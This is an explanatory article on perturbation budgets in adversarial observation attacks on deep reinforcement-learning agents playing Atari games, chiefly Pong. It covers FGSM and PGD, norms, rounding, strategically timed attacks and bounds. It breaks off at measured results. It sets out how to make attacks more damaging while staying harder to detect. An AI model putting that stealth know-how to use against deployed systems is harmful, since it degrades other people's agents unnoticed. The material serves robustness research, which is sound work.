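# Perturbation budgets in adversarial attacks on game-playing agents: damage against detectability

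## Background: game-playing agents and attacks on what they see

An adversarial attack on a game-playing agent is a deliberate, usually small change to what the agent sees, designed to make it play badly. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), caps the size of that change at each step of the game. Researchers run such attacks mostly to find out how fragile a trained agent is. Most of their measurements come from games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. These games became a standard test for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a score by trial and error.

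### How an agent plays Pong

The game Pong can illustrate nearly all the terms needed here. The agent controls the right-hand paddle, the computer controls the left, and each side tries to put the ball past the other. At every time step the agent receives an *observation*, here an image of the screen, and chooses an *action*. Farama's *Pong*, the reference page for the software version, lists six actions. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked each one by hand and found only three distinct effects: moving the paddle up, moving it down, and doing nothing. The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it.

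The agent earns a reward of +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. An *episode* is one complete game, which ends when either side has 21 points, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) sets out. The *return* is the total reward over the episode. In Pong that is simply the winning or losing margin: a 21–19 win is a return of +2, and the whole scale runs from −21 to +21. (Training algorithms usually discount, so that a reward k steps away counts for only γ^k of its value, with γ a little below 1. For measuring play under attack the plain sum is more useful, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, average it over ten episodes.)

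*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reported average Pong scores of −20.4 for random play, −3 for an expert human after about two hours of practice, and 20 for the paper's own agent. The lowest possible score is −21, so an attack can take at most about 41 points from a good agent. Random play already scores within a point of that minimum.

Their agent was a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network has one output per action, and each output estimates the return that the agent will collect from this moment on if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so the same input leads to the same action every time. (In tests Mnih and colleagues also let the agent move at random 5% of the time, and the DQN literature uses the letter ε for that rate. Here ε means the perturbation budget only.)

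A policy-gradient agent instead uses a network that outputs a probability for each action, and it draws its action from that distribution. Training raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than the agent expected and lowers the rest. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced one such method, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a later one. A perturbation changes a DQN's action only if it makes another action's estimated value the highest, whereas even a tiny perturbation can slightly change the action probabilities of an A3C or PPO agent.

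### What reaches the network

The network receives a processed version of the screen. An Atari frame is 210 × 160 pixels with a palette of 128 colours, and the console draws 60 frames a second. In the 2013 design, the agent sees only every fourth frame and repeats its last action in between. Software converts each of those frames to greyscale, shrinks it to 110 × 84 and crops it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It then stacks the last four processed frames, because a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction. Huang and colleagues also rescale the brightness values to run from 0 to 1. An attacker changes the resulting observation, a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

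This pipeline already discards a lot of information. When the agent saw only every fourth frame, the lasers in Space Invaders disappeared because they blink at that period, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game. The format nonetheless remained in use. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls it canonical, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses nearly the same steps, with a direct resize to 84 × 84 and a pixel-by-pixel maximum over two frames to stop objects from flickering. Kos and Song, however, use 42 × 42 frames, which have a quarter as many pixels, so comparing their budgets with those in other papers requires care.

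### Where the attack enters

An observation attack alters what the agent sees and leaves the game itself unchanged. In Atari experiments the usual place for it is the last link of the chain, after the preprocessing and just before the network. That is where *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) inserts its attacker in Pong. One step of play under attack then looks as follows, in the notation (slightly simplified) of *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026):

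$$o_t^{\text{adv}} = o_t + \delta_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t^{\text{adv}}), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the true observation $o_t$, and the policy $\pi$ picks its action $a_t$ from the altered version. The game then moves to its next state $s_{t+1}$ according to its ordinary rules $P$, using the *true* state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. In Pong, for example, the perturbation doesn't move the ball, but it can make the agent send the paddle to the wrong place.

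All the harm therefore passes through the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, make this vivid with a toy game of three states. The policy that is best in the absence of an attacker collects nothing at all once the attacker misreports which state the agent is in. A policy that acts at random collects as much as it did before, since it never used the observation in the first place. An agent is open to this kind of attack only because it pays attention to its input, and a good agent has to. (It also matters here that Pong's six actions have three effects. An attack that pushes the agent from one "up" button to the other has changed its action and achieved nothing.)

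Some related attacks change something other than what the agent sees. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they target the state, action, reward or model. Someone can change the game itself, as *JAXtari* (2026) does for research with Pong variants in which the opponent moves at random or the ball no longer accelerates. Another of its variants changes the reward by giving the player two extra points for speeding up the ball. The attacker can also be the opponent, in which case, as Zhang and colleagues point out, both players see the true state and the opponent's moves change it. Only an observation attack has a true picture to compare with the altered one, so it makes sense to ask how large the alteration was, and a detector has something to look for.

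### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker, unlike a black-box attacker, has the agent's network weights and can use them to compute how each of the 28,224 input values affects the output.

"Black-box" attackers differ in how much they know and can access. Those in Huang and colleagues' experiments can train on the game. One kind knows the network's architecture and training algorithm and lacks only the random starting weights, while the other does not know the algorithm either. Both train a substitute agent, develop perturbations against it, and use them on the real target in the hope that the two networks share the same weak spots, a property researchers call transferability. The attacker in the 2026 work on robot controllers has less, only some recordings of the task done safely. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which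 concerns teams of agents, is stricter still, with an attacker that has no access to the agents' actions, rewards, weights or training environment and cannot query the policies. In the harsher of its two settings, the attacker cannot even read the observations it is altering.

All of these attackers need a way to alter the agent's input while it is playing. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) criticizes most of the literature for relying on this access. The criticism is fair for deployed systems, but it matters less for robustness tests, because the tester owns the agent and can alter its input at will.

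### The attack problem

Over an episode of $T$ steps with rewards $r_t$, the attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } t,$$

that is, to make the expected return as low as possible while no single perturbation is larger than ε. The double bars stand for a norm, a way to measure size. In the most common choice, ℓ∞, the condition says that no input value may move by more than ε.

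Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker who can write to the agent's input could just send it a black screen, but somebody would notice. Huang and colleagues describe the limit as a way to make the perturbation less noticeable to a human observer, and Zhang and colleagues want the altered observation to remain meaningful, if inaccurate. The budget is therefore a rough stand-in for detectability, even before anyone has built a detector.

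The problem as written is hard because perturbing one frame changes the paddle's later position, and with it every later observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy the strongest attacker satisfies a recursive equation. Repeated updates could solve this equation in a game with a handful of states, but an Atari observation has too many allowed versions to enumerate. The basic gradient attacks therefore use a substitute goal, pushing the network away from its preferred action in each frame. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent plays well, so its preferred action is the right one. The worst possible attack with the same ε reduces the return by at least as much as these attacks do, and perhaps by much more.

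The standard way to do the pushing is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who devised it for image classifiers:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

- $x$ is the observation, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $y$ the network's output, a weight for each action.
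- $J$ is the loss, the quantity that the attacker wants to raise. For a policy, Huang and colleagues use the cross-entropy between $y$ and a distribution that puts everything on the preferred action. This comes to minus the logarithm of that action's probability. If the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.9, $J$ is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is about 0.69.
- $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient with respect to the input: for each of the 28,224 values, how fast $J$ rises as that value rises.
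- $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and discards how steep the slope is.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step, so every value with a non-zero slope moves by exactly the full budget.
- $\eta$ is the resulting perturbation, which the attacker adds to $x$. (It plays the part of $\delta_t$ above.)

A DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so almost any tiny change to the input leaves its choice unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add a step, using a softmax to turn the DQN's value estimates into probabilities. They do this only to calculate the gradient, and the agent still plays as before.

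Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. If the output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with average absolute weight $m$, then moving every input by ε in its worst direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. No input changes by more than ε, but the shift grows with the number of inputs. For an Atari observation and ε = 0.001, the shift is about $28m$, as much as flipping 28 pixels of average weight from black to white. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, since its expected effect on the sum is zero.

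Real networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original observation becomes less reliable further from that observation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small sign steps instead of one large one. It recomputes the gradient at each step and moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard stronger attack.

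In 2017, Huang and colleagues and, independently, Kos and Song published the first studies to use these methods against agents that had finished training. Behzadan and Munir (2017) had attacked a Pong-playing DQN slightly earlier, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, but Huang and colleagues class that work as interference with training. Pong has remained a test case, and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it among six Atari games.

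In all of these attacks, someone has to choose ε. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), a manual for one of the early attack libraries, notes that for image classifiers a larger value makes a mistake more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a human to detect. A game goes on for hundreds or thousands of steps. To make an agent lose a match of Pong, the attacker has to cause many wrong actions, and each altered frame is another chance to get caught. Choosing ε therefore means weighing damage against the risk of detection over a whole game.

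## What epsilon measures, and what it leaves out

A reader can learn very little from a budget of ε = 0.001 without knowing the norm, the scale of the input values and the number of steps under attack. Depending on these, 0.001 can mean a change too small for an ordinary image file to record or a bright new object in the middle of the game.

### Three norms and their matched budgets

For a perturbation δ with $d$ values, the three usual norms are

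$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the perturbation measures 0.4 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.7 in ℓ1.

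To compare attackers under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms at the same ε, Huang and colleagues set each limit to the size, in that norm, of a perturbation that changes every input value by exactly ε. The limits are ε, ε√d and εd, where d is the number of input values. For the Atari input, d is 28,224 and √d is 168, so at ε = 0.001 the limits are 0.001 in ℓ∞, 0.168 in ℓ2 and about 28.2 in ℓ1.

They then worked out the most harmful perturbation within each limit, on the assumption that the loss is linear near the original observation. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss, the three perturbations look very different:

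- **ℓ∞:** ε sign(g), which is ordinary FGSM. The result is a grain of ±0.001 spread over the whole picture, far too faint for anyone to see.
- **ℓ2:** ε√d · g/‖g‖₂. Each value moves in proportion to its slope, so the change gathers where the network is most sensitive (in Pong, presumably around the ball and the paddles) and fades out elsewhere. Even if all of it went into one value, that value could move by only 0.168, about a sixth of the full range. That could make a faint smudge but not a ball.
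- **ℓ1:** the attacker pushes the value with the steepest slope as far as it will go, to 0 or to 1, then the next steepest, until the total reaches εd. That is enough to take 28 values from black to white, or seven pixels in each of the four frames. A pixel that starts out mid-grey has only half as far to go, so the budget covers more of those.

In Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 example from Pong, the best use of the budget was to draw a "fake" ball below the real one. The DQN agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

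Matching the budgets in this way doesn't make the three attackers equally strong. Any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit also satisfies the matched ℓ2 limit, and any perturbation within the ℓ2 limit satisfies the matched ℓ1 limit, because

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The ℓ1 attacker can thus make every perturbation the other two can, and many more. Huang and colleagues found that ℓ1 attacks lowered the return most at a given ε, a result that the matching rule itself makes likely.

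### Grey levels and rounding

An ordinary digital image stores each brightness value in 8 bits, which allows 256 grey levels from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039, so ε is easier to picture as a number of grey levels.

| ε per value (ℓ∞) | In grey levels | Matched ℓ2 limit | Values that can go from black to white under the matched ℓ1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
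| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.168 | 28 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.84 | 141 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.68 | 282 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 8.4 | 1,411 |

(The last column is just the fraction ε of all the input values. At ε = 0.05 the ℓ1 attacker can repaint a twentieth of the picture.)

An ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 changes each pixel by at most about a quarter of a grey level. If the attacker raises a pixel from level 100 to 100.26 and any later step stores the image in 8 bits, rounding returns the pixel to 100. Rounding removes changes smaller than half a level, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.002. It enlarges changes slightly above that to a whole level, so a perturbation of 0.0025 becomes 0.0039 and exceeds its budget. Software that drops the fraction instead of rounding would turn a pixel lowered from 100 to 99.74 into 99.

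Huang and colleagues report that their ℓ∞ example in Pong made the agent miss the ball, even though the perturbed frame is identical to the original once both are in 8-bit form. The attacker adds the perturbation at the network's input, after the frame has been converted to the 0–1 scale. The values there are floating-point numbers with steps much finer than 1/255, and they are not converted back to 8 bits, so the perturbation is not rounded away.

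Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that if a sensor discards everything below 1/255 of the range, an image classifier has no good reason to react to smaller differences. Networks react to them anyway, and a test at ε = 0.001 exposes this weakness. But an attacker who can reach only the screen, or an 8-bit video signal, can't deliver such a perturbation. The smallest change they can make to a pixel in the original frame is one grey level, and shrinking the frame to 84 × 84 then blends that pixel with its neighbours.

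Later work on Pong makes the same simplification. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) keeps attacked pixels between black and white but does not require them to be whole grey levels.

### Why published values cannot be compared bare

Two well-known papers use an epsilon of 0.007, but it represents a different amount of pixel change in each. Goodfellow and colleagues used it against GoogLeNet, an image classifier, where it equals one grey level on the network's input scale. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used it on Atari inputs between 0 and 1, where it equals 1.8 grey levels.

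The content of the images also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε as high as 0.25, on a 0–1 scale, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A change of that size, 64 grey levels, would badly degrade a photograph. People can still read the MNIST digits easily because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper.

Epsilon also leaves out the number of input values. Kos and Song also attacked Pong at ε = 0.001, but on a single 42 × 42 frame. That input has 1,764 values, compared with 28,224 in Huang and colleagues' attack. The matched ℓ1 budget would be 1.8, less than it takes to change two pixels across their full range. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, if the average weight is the same, the same ε has one-sixteenth of the effect it has on the larger input.

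*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* uses ℓ2 budgets of 1.5 for Atari games and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, and 2.0 for a football simulator. To compare these with an ℓ∞ budget, we can spread them evenly over the input by dividing by √d, where d is the number of input values. For Atari, this gives 1.5/168, or about 0.009 per value (2.3 grey levels). The control tasks use four colour frames, or 84,672 values, so the same budget comes to 0.005 per value. The football input has 27,648 values, so its budget comes to 0.012 per value.

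All three conversions assume inputs between 0 and 1. The paper gives the greyscale conversion and frame size for its Atari input, but not the range of values. If the values ran from 0 to 255, 1.5 would be about a thirtieth of Huang and colleagues' ℓ2 budget at ε = 0.001. The 0–1 range is much more likely, because the paper's attacks take Pong agents from near-perfect scores to near-total defeat, but the paper should have stated the range.

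Even converting an ℓ2 limit to a "per value" figure is only a convention, because the attacker does not have to spread the change evenly. A limit of $B$ lets the attacker push up to $B^2$ values across their full range, so a limit of 1.5 also allows two pixels to go from black to white while the rest stay the same.

The frame stack adds a complication specific to games, because each frame stays in the agent's input for four consecutive steps. An attacker who perturbs the whole stack at every step can alter the same frame in four different ways. Kumar and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it amounts to rewriting the agent's memory. Their attacker perturbs each frame once, when it arrives, and the altered frame stays in the stack. The attacker therefore controls 7,056 new values per step instead of 28,224, and cannot revise earlier changes.

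### How many steps to attack

ε caps the change at any single step, but it doesn't limit how many steps an attacker perturbs, which is also part of the budget. Huang and colleagues perturbed every step. In Pong that is wasteful, since a wrong move while the ball is travelling away from the paddle rarely loses a point.

Kos and Song tested three ways of doing less, all on a Pong agent trained with A3C and all at ε = 0.001:

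- They perturbed every tenth frame and left the frames in between clean. This came to about 125 perturbed frames per episode and was not very effective.
- They computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the following frames. This worked as well as the full attack. It saves the attacker computation but no exposure, because every frame still carries a perturbation.
- They perturbed a frame only when the agent's value function, its own estimate of the reward to come, was above 1.4. A high value means that the agent is about to score. This took about 120 perturbed frames per episode and was very effective.

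Attacks with blind and value-guided timing used perturbations of the same size on nearly the same number of frames, yet the damage differed greatly. Although this evidence comes from one game and one training algorithm, it shows that even together, ε and the number of perturbed frames don't determine the damage.

Lin and colleagues wrote the count into the attack problem itself. For an episode of $L$ steps, a switch $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker perturbs step $t$ and 0 if not, and the attacker solves

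$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\right] \quad \text{with observations } s_t + b_t\,\delta_t \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma.$$

Γ (gamma) is the cap on attacked steps. There are $2^L$ ways to set the switches, so an exact solution is out of reach. Lin and colleagues use a rule of thumb instead, which they call the strategically timed attack. At each step they compute the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions,

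$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t),$$

and attack only if the gap reaches a threshold β. (For a DQN they use the same softmax step as Huang and colleagues.) When the ball is far away the agent hardly cares what it does and $c$ is small. When the ball is about to reach its side, one action is clearly right and $c$ is large. At those moments the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take its *least* preferred action, using a slower optimization method than FGSM and the ℓ∞ limit of 0.007.

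They tested this attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Chopper Command), adjusting β to vary the share of steps attacked. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them.

The rule selects the steps where the agent most strongly prefers one action, and changing its choice there may take a larger perturbation. Attacking fewer steps may therefore require a larger ε at each one.

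The strategically timed attack did less well when *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* retested it. In Pong, an A3C agent scored 21 without interference, −20.4 under FGSM at every step, −19.4 under Kos and Song's value-guided attack, and −10.8 under the strategically timed attack. In Chopper Command, a DQN's score fell from 3,556 to 401, 770 and 1,181 under the same three attacks. The paper attributes the timed attack's weaker results to the difficulty of finding the critical states. The 25% figure is therefore best read as an average that depends on the game and on a well-chosen threshold.

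Other researchers have attacked far fewer steps. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a "critical point attack", which predicts the next few steps and attacks where the predicted damage is greatest. According to Ilahi and colleagues, it needs one attacked step in the driving simulator TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout. Two wrong moves can lose a point in Pong but could hardly lose a match to 21, so these counts presumably refer to a single failure. The paper also describes training a second agent, the "antagonist", to decide at each step whether to attack and which wrong action to induce. This method needed fewer than five attacked steps in four simulated robot tasks.

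An attacker can also perturb far fewer steps than its cap allows, so exposure depends on the number of steps it actually attacks. In *Less is More* (2024), a study of simulated driving, the learned attacker perturbed about three steps per episode on average, far below its cap, and raising the cap in training did not clearly change that number. In most settings, attacking three or four steps, about 10% of an episode, caused a collision more than 70% of the time.

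### Per-step and per-episode limits

A cap on each step and a cap on the number of steps are two separate numbers. Kumar and colleagues replace both with one ℓ2 budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \;\le\; B.$$

The attacker may divide $B$ over the steps in any way. Kumar and colleagues' attack on DQN agents considers only actions that the agent rates well below its best one, and looks for the most damaging of these that it can induce with the remaining budget. It stops enlarging the perturbation as soon as the agent's choice changes, and keeps the rest of the budget for later steps. If it can't induce any such action, it leaves the frame unperturbed.

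Because ℓ2 sizes add up as squares, attacking a quarter of the steps only halves the episode total. For example, changing every value of a new 84 × 84 frame by 0.001 has an ℓ2 size of 0.084. The total is 0.084 × √1000, or about 2.7, over 1,000 steps and about 1.3 over 250 steps. An attacker with a fixed $B$ who attacks a quarter as often can therefore make each perturbation twice as large.

A per-step limit keeps every frame close to the original but doesn't restrict how many frames the attacker perturbs. Under an episode limit, each perturbation counts toward a total, but no frame has a separate cap, so the attacker may use the whole total on one glaring change. In the worst case that Kumar and colleagues construct for their robustness proof, the attacker applies all of $B$ to one value of the first observation.

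An episode budget also depends on how long the episode is. Kumar and colleagues' main Pong experiments end after one point, typically about 100 steps. In a full match, each point is nearly a fresh start, and the budget needed to lower the agent's average result grows with the square root of the number of points played. If a budget of $b$ makes the agent lose one point, making it lose 21 takes about 4.6$b$. A value of $B$ from the one-point game therefore isn't comparable to one from a full match.

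### Position, consistency over time and natural appearance

Randomly shuffling a perturbation's values among the pixels doesn't change any of the three norms. Seven bright pixels have the same size in every norm whether they are scattered over the background or grouped in the shape of a ball, but only the group looks like part of the game. Changing the signs of the values doesn't affect the norms either. Raising every value by 0.01 makes the picture very slightly brighter, as a change of screen setting might, while raising some values and lowering the rest by 0.01 produces grain.

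The position of the changed pixels matters especially in games because the important objects are often tiny. A modest ℓ1 budget may be enough to erase Pong's ball and redraw it somewhere else. The agent then receives an ordinary but false picture of Pong. The change can't be detected from that frame alone, though the ball's path over several frames might reveal it.

The norms also don't measure how a perturbation changes over time. A pattern that stays fixed from frame to frame resembles a smudge on the screen, while one that the attacker recomputes for each observation flickers up to 15 times a second. Both can have the same ε at every step and the same total over the episode. Kos and Song's reused perturbation falls between the two, since it stays fixed for ten frames and then changes. A universal perturbation never changes, because the attacker computes a single pattern in advance and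 adds it to every observation.

The norm of a perturbation does not reliably indicate how natural the altered frame looks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* compares attacked frames from Pong and Chopper Command using mean squared error, which is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by $d$, and structural similarity (SSIM), which scores how well the local patterns of two images agree. An attack that generated its frames with a neural network scored well on SSIM despite a large squared error. FGSM left visible noise, and lowering its ε hid the noise but weakened the attack.

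## How a larger budget lowers the average return

A perturbation can lower the agent's score only by changing its actions. The effect of the budget ε on the score therefore depends on how large a perturbation it takes to change one action and on what happens when many actions change over an episode.

### When a perturbation flips an action

Suppose a DQN agent in Pong prefers "up" and has "down" as its only alternative. Let $G(x)$ be the gap between the two estimated values when the agent sees the observation $x$. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction shrinks the gap:

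$$G(x+\delta) \approx G(x) + \nabla G(x)\cdot\delta = G(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla G(x)\|_1.$$

(The ℓ1 norm appears, although the budget is an ℓ∞ one, because every slope contributes its full absolute size.) The agent switches to "down" once the result falls below zero. The smallest budget at which the attack changes the action in this state, its *flip threshold*, is therefore

$$\varepsilon_{\text{flip}} = \frac{G(x)}{\|\nabla G(x)\|_1}.$$

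If the gap is 0.2 and the gradient norm is 50, the flip threshold is 0.2/50 = 0.004, or about one grey level. At ε = 0.003 the gap shrinks to 0.05, but the agent still moves up, so the attack does no damage. At ε = 0.005 the gap is −0.05 and the agent moves the paddle the wrong way. A norm of 50 over 28,224 input values is an average slope below 0.002, so changing one typical value from black to white would barely move the gap.

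When the agent has two actions, FGSM pushes in exactly this direction. When it has more, each alternative action has its own gap and gradient, and the one that needs the smallest perturbation sets the threshold. The linear approximation is usually decent over such short distances. Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often learn piecewise linear functions with surprisingly large pieces.

Many attackers don't have the exact gradient for the frame in front of them, and the same arithmetic gives the price of that. Let $f$ be the share of the gradient's ℓ1 norm that sits on values the perturbation moves in the right direction. The rest of the perturbation works against the attacker, so the threshold becomes

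$$\varepsilon_{\text{flip}} = \frac{G(x)}{(2f-1)\,\|\nabla G(x)\|_1}.$$

FGSM with full access to the network has $f = 1$. In the example, a perturbation that gets three quarters of the weight right needs ε = 0.008, and one that gets 60% right needs 0.02. At 50%, the helpful and harmful parts cancel, so no budget is enough in the linear model. Random noise is close to that case. If all the slopes are of similar size, noise of ±0.004 typically moves the gap by about 0.001, but the attacker needs to move it by 0.2.

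An A3C or PPO agent's play gets worse gradually as ε grows, with no sharp threshold of this kind, because a perturbation only shifts the odds of each action. If the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.9, a perturbation that lowers the log-odds by 1.1 reduces that probability to 0.75, and one that lowers them by 2.2 reduces it to 0.5.

### How flips add up over a game

Suppose that winning a rally takes five correct decisions, that one wrong decision loses it, and that the attack flips each decision independently with probability $q$. The agent then wins a rally with probability $(1-q)^5$. At $q = 0.1$ it loses 41% of its rallies, and at $q = 0.5$ it loses 97%. For an agent that never drops a point when left alone, the expected result of a match to 21 follows from the same model:

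| Chance that the attack flips a decision | Rallies lost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +21 |
| 0.01 | 5% | +20 |
| 0.05 | 23% | +15 |
| 0.1 | 41% | +6 |
| 0.2 | 67% | −11 |
| 0.5 | 97% | −20 |

An attack that flips one decision in five is enough to turn a perfect record into a clear defeat. Rallies with more decisions are even more fragile. The agent loses half its rallies when the attack flips 13% of decisions if each rally has five decisions, but 3.4% is enough if each has twenty.

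Let $F(\varepsilon)$ be the share of decisions whose flip threshold lies below ε. The agent still wins a share $(1-F(\varepsilon))^5$ of rallies. While ε is below nearly all the thresholds, $F$ is close to zero and the return should hardly change. As ε passes through the range where most thresholds lie, the fifth power makes the return fall much faster than $F$ rises. After that, the agent loses almost every rally, and flipping the remaining decisions gains the attacker almost nothing because the score is already near its minimum.

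The model treats every mistake as fatal, which is not true of real mistakes. For a DQN, the gap estimates how much return a mistake loses, since it is the difference between the returns the DQN predicts after "up" and after "down". If those estimates are right and we ignore discounting, the total loss is the expected sum of the gaps at all the steps where the attack changed the action. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* uses a general version of this identity, the performance difference lemma, in its proofs.

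At a given ε, the attack can only flip decisions whose gap is below $\varepsilon\|\nabla G\|_1$. With a gradient norm of 50 and ε = 0.001, no single flip loses the agent more than 0.05 of a point. Turning a won rally into a lost one loses the agent two points, so it takes at least 40 flips, compared with 10 at ε = 0.004. If thresholds are spread evenly near zero, doubling ε doubles both the number of flips and the average loss per flip, so the total loss grows about fourfold, which makes the start of the curve even flatter.

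A tiny perturbation at every step can make an agent lose a game of Pong, probably because the agent never gets a chance to recover. One wrong move does little harm if the agent can correct it at the next step, but under a constant attack the paddle keeps drifting until it can no longer reach the ball in time. Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame left the agent nine clean frames in which to recover, and it did little damage.

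### What theory guarantees

A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as ε rises. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe this in terms of policies. An attacker who shows the agent $h(s)$ instead of $s$ in effect replaces its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ with $\pi(\cdot \mid h(s))$. Each ε thus defines a set of policies that the attacker can impose, and this set grows with ε. They prove that an optimal attack always exists on the outer edge of the set, so an attacker who has found the right direction to push the agent's behaviour should push as far as the budget permits.

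Finding the right direction is the difficult part. Sun and colleagues call most earlier attacks "myopic" because these attacks only try to stop the agent from taking its best action now. A stronger attacker would steer the agent towards a trap several steps ahead, even if some moves before it look harmless.

Zhang and colleagues bound the damage that even the strongest attacker can do. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the discounted reward that the agent expects from state $s$ without an attacker, $\tilde V(s)$ the same under the strongest attacker, and $B(s)$ the set of observations that the budget allows in place of $s$. Then

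$$\max_s \big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V(s)\big\} \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|.$$

Here $\max|R|$ is the largest reward in a single step, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If a perturbation changes the probability of "up" from 0.9 to 0.6 and of "down" from 0.1 to 0.4, the distance is 0.3. The budget enters only through $B(s)$. If a small ε can barely shift the action probabilities in any state, the agent can't lose much.

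For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and +1, the bound is very loose. α is 19,802, but discounted rewards in such a game always total between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the discounted return by more than 200. The bound is informative only when no allowed perturbation, in any state, shifts the action probabilities by more than about 1%.

For a DQN, the distance between two fixed choices is either 0 or 1, so the bound on the loss takes only two values. It is zero, correctly, if ε is below every flip threshold in the game, and 19,802 if any state has a threshold below ε.

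The bound is loose largely because it takes the maximum over all states, including ones that the agent seldom visits. The distance also ignores what the actions do, so a switch from one of Pong's "up" buttons to the other counts as the largest possible change in policy, even though it doesn't lower the return. Finally, α grows with roughly the square of the agent's planning horizon (about 100 steps at γ = 0.99), as if every deviation did severe, lasting damage. Zhang and colleagues mainly use the result as a reason to train agents whose action probabilities barely change under small perturbations, and the size of α doesn't matter for that purpose.

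### Measured curves for Atari agents

Huang and colleagues measured the average return over ten episodes at several values of ε in Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO). For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three with scores within 80% of the best.

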